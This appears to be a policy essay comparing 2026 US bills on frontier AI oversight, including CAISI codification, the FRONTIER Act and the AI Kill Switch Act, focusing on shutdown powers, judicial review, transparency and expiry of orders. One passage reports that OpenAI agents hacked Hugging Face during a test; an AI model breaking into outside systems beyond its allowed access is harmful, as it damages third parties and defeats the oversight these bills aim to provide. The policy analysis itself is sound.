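| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | In committee since July | The ability to shut a system down; incident reports; obeying emergency orders | Which companies and systems it covers, updated every year; what to order after an incident |
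| Senator Cantwell's framework | Principles from October, without bill text | Testing, audits, public disclosure and incident reports | The safety standards themselves; Congress would still have to choose the penalties |
| Center for American Progress proposal | An idea from a think tank, without bill text | Obeying a temporary restriction that a court could review | Unclear until somebody drafts it |

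H.R. 9363 would mostly make permanent what CAISI already does. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) lets developers sign voluntary testing agreements and gives the centre no power to regulate or enforce. It would authorise $20 million a year. Roll Call reported that Representative Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. According to Transformer, a House budget rule also kept the committee from going above $20 million.

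Transformer expects codification to protect CAISI from political interference, but the bill wouldn't have prevented most of what happened in 2026. The Commerce Department would appoint the director, and nothing in the text protects that person from dismissal. Publishing assessments would be optional. The bill would have helped in one respect, by requiring the White House to include the director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy and letting the director send assessments straight to the National Security Council.

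One clause of the committee's text would bar any government from regulating an activity on the basis of information that a developer gave CAISI about it. This would encourage developers to be frank, because they could show CAISI a dangerous flaw without fearing that officials would base an order on what they disclosed. The text doesn't make clear whether CAISI's own test results would count as the developer's information. If they did, the CAISI staff who best understand a danger might be unable to help the officials who have the power to act on it.

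The draft Great American AI Act went further. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their risk assessments, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and CAISI would have licensed the auditors who checked them. The Commerce Secretary would have appointed CAISI's director, and states would have lost the power to regulate frontier model development for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The draft lost most of its Democratic support because of the limit on state regulation.

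In July its sponsors, Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, put many of its provisions on frontier models into the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The new bill covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for companies that earn and spend the most. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license the auditors, and the bill doesn't mention CAISI. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates the under secretary's position in one line of its definitions and provides no budget and no special power to hire experts.

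A weak federal office would matter more if states couldn't fill the gap. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names frontier-safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as the target. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The text of the new version had not appeared by the end of November.

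Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, wants NIST to write safety standards and wants both the government and outside groups to test models continuously. An aide told Roll Call that penalties would have to be settled in later negotiations (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Earlier that year she co-sponsored a bill for voluntary standards, so she has moved some way towards compulsion.

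Bills that Congress doesn't pass by early January will expire and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that it is still unclear what form AI legislation will take. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but uncertain timing because of divided government.

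### Five questions for two of the bills

Both the FRONTIER Act and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let officials shut down a model. The disputes over older agencies suggest that before Congress grants such a power, it should check where the power comes from, who can see the standard, what happens to a developer who refuses, who can sue, and when the power expires.

Both bills clearly improve on the June export order's source of power, because Congress would grant the power openly and nobody would have to find it in an old law. The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", roughly a serious risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Every regulation under the Act must go through notice and comment. Officials may raise the threshold of 10^26 operations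 but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained with fewer would fall outside even the emergency power.

The AI Kill Switch Act gives officials more discretion. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a "covered incident", which includes any case where an AI system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, that could include a shopping assistant that keeps ordering the wrong groceries. The department would also redefine every year which companies and systems the law covers. Its first definitions would be due within 90 days, which is very little time for notice and comment, so it might claim good cause to skip some steps.

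The standards would be easier to see than the classified threshold under Executive Order 14409, but much would still be hidden from outsiders. The FRONTIER Act requires the Secretary to publish final emergency orders, with redactions, but not the provisional orders that come first, which would go to the developer and to committees of Congress. The bill also gives the Secretary an odd incentive not to publish methods for judging the risk, because a final order must include a technical assessment only if there are published methods for it to apply. Under the Kill Switch Act, Congress would get a report on each order, but the department wouldn't have to publish anything about the order.

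Guidance could also become binding in practice under the FRONTIER Act. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test is very loose, so the Under Secretary would probably issue recommendations on how to apply it. The bill shields auditors from most lawsuits, and an auditor who follows the Under Secretary's "regulations, guidelines, or recommendations" can't lose that protection. Auditors would also depend on the Under Secretary to keep their licences. They would be unwise to ignore even a recommendation, and would pass it on to the developers they audit.

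A developer who defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day under the FRONTIER Act, with up to ten years in prison for a wilful violation, and up to $20 million a day under the Kill Switch Act. But neither bill requires a developer to give the government a model before release. The review under the executive order would formally stay voluntary, though a developer still couldn't be sure what would happen if it refused.

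The FRONTIER Act would at least make it harder to punish a refusal by other means. Its emergency power would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over a violation. But this limit would apply only when officials act wholly or substantially because of such a risk. A Commerce Secretary who cited foreign espionage, or gave no reason, as Lutnick did in June, could argue that it didn't apply. The limit would also do little about requests made by phone, because a company that quietly agrees to wait has no wish to sue.

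The rules on lawsuits are the weakest part of the FRONTIER Act. If Lutnick had used it on 12 June instead of export law, he would have had to give Anthropic a preliminary basis for the order and the criteria for lifting it. Anthropic could have asked for a hearing by 22 June, at which Lutnick would have had to show adequate evidence. He would have had until 22 July to decide. But the bill bars courts from reviewing a provisional order until a final one replaces it, except on constitutional grounds, and the provisional order could have lasted until 27 July. The real shutdown ended on 30 June, so a shutdown of the same length under the bill might well have ended before a judge reviewed it, as happened under export law.

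Once the Secretary issued a final order, the developer could sue in a federal court in Washington. It couldn't wait to contest the order in an enforcement case, because the bill forbids courts to re-examine a final order there. Companies have often had to test guidance by waiting for enforcement. The Kill Switch Act is more generous to companies, which could petition an appeals court within 60 days of an order without waiting for a second one, though they would have to obey the order in the meantime. Neither bill expressly lets customers such as Legion LegalTech challenge an order. Neither lets citizens sue an agency for failing to act, which people who fear weak regulators would want.

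The Kill Switch Act does much worse on when an order ends. It sets no expiry date and no criteria for lifting an order, so a company that missed the 60-day deadline would depend on the department's goodwill. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary can't issue another on the same facts. This ban on repeat orders is close to the rule the Supreme Court imposed on the Securities and Exchange Commission in 1978. A final order lasts 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it indefinitely by making a new finding each time. Every renewal would be open to review, so officials couldn't keep renewing an order for years without giving reasons.

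The powers themselves, including the power to shut a model down, would never expire under either bill. H.R. 9363, by contrast, would close CAISI after five years unless Congress renewed it, even though CAISI can only ask for cooperation.

### The case for leaving officials room

Tight limits also have drawbacks, especially when the technology changes quickly. Notice and comment can take years, and OpenAI released two major models between July and September 2026. A rule describing the first model's dangerous abilities might have been out of date for the second.

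Legislators can also write a definition that excludes the incidents it was meant to cover. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. But the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test, with an unreleased model. If legislators can leave out an incident disclosed that same week, they are unlikely to anticipate the next year's incidents. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers models that a company uses only internally, but officials would still have to show a risk of catastrophe.

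Strict limits might also push officials back to informal requests. If a formal order requires a written finding and a hearing, quietly asking a developer to delay a launch becomes more attractive, and the events of June showed that asking can be enough. A legal power that is practical to use could reduce that temptation and give the developer some protection.

These arguments support some kinds of discretion much better than others. Officials need freedom to decide which abilities are dangerous, because those abilities change with each generation of models. Just Security argues that tests of hacking ability are relatively objective, since a model either exploits a flaw or doesn't, while tests for help with biological weapons are more contested. Congress could therefore be more specific about hacking and leave officials more freedom on biology.

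Time limits and requirements for written reasons don't become outdated when models improve. The Securities and Exchange Commission needed to judge quickly when to halt trading in a stock, but fast markets did not require it to issue 37 consecutive orders without a hearing. The better argument against procedural requirements is that officials may have to act in the first few days of an emergency before they can explain themselves fully. The FRONTIER Act allows for this with its provisional orders. Congress could allow officials to act that quickly and still let a judge review the order after, say, ten days.

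An office also needs experts to use its discretion well. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to decide what every large developer's safety plan must contain, starting without a staff. CAISI has people who could help, though it lost two important ones over the summer when Fall and Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, left. An office without enough experts of its own would probably have to copy many of its rules from plans companies had already written.
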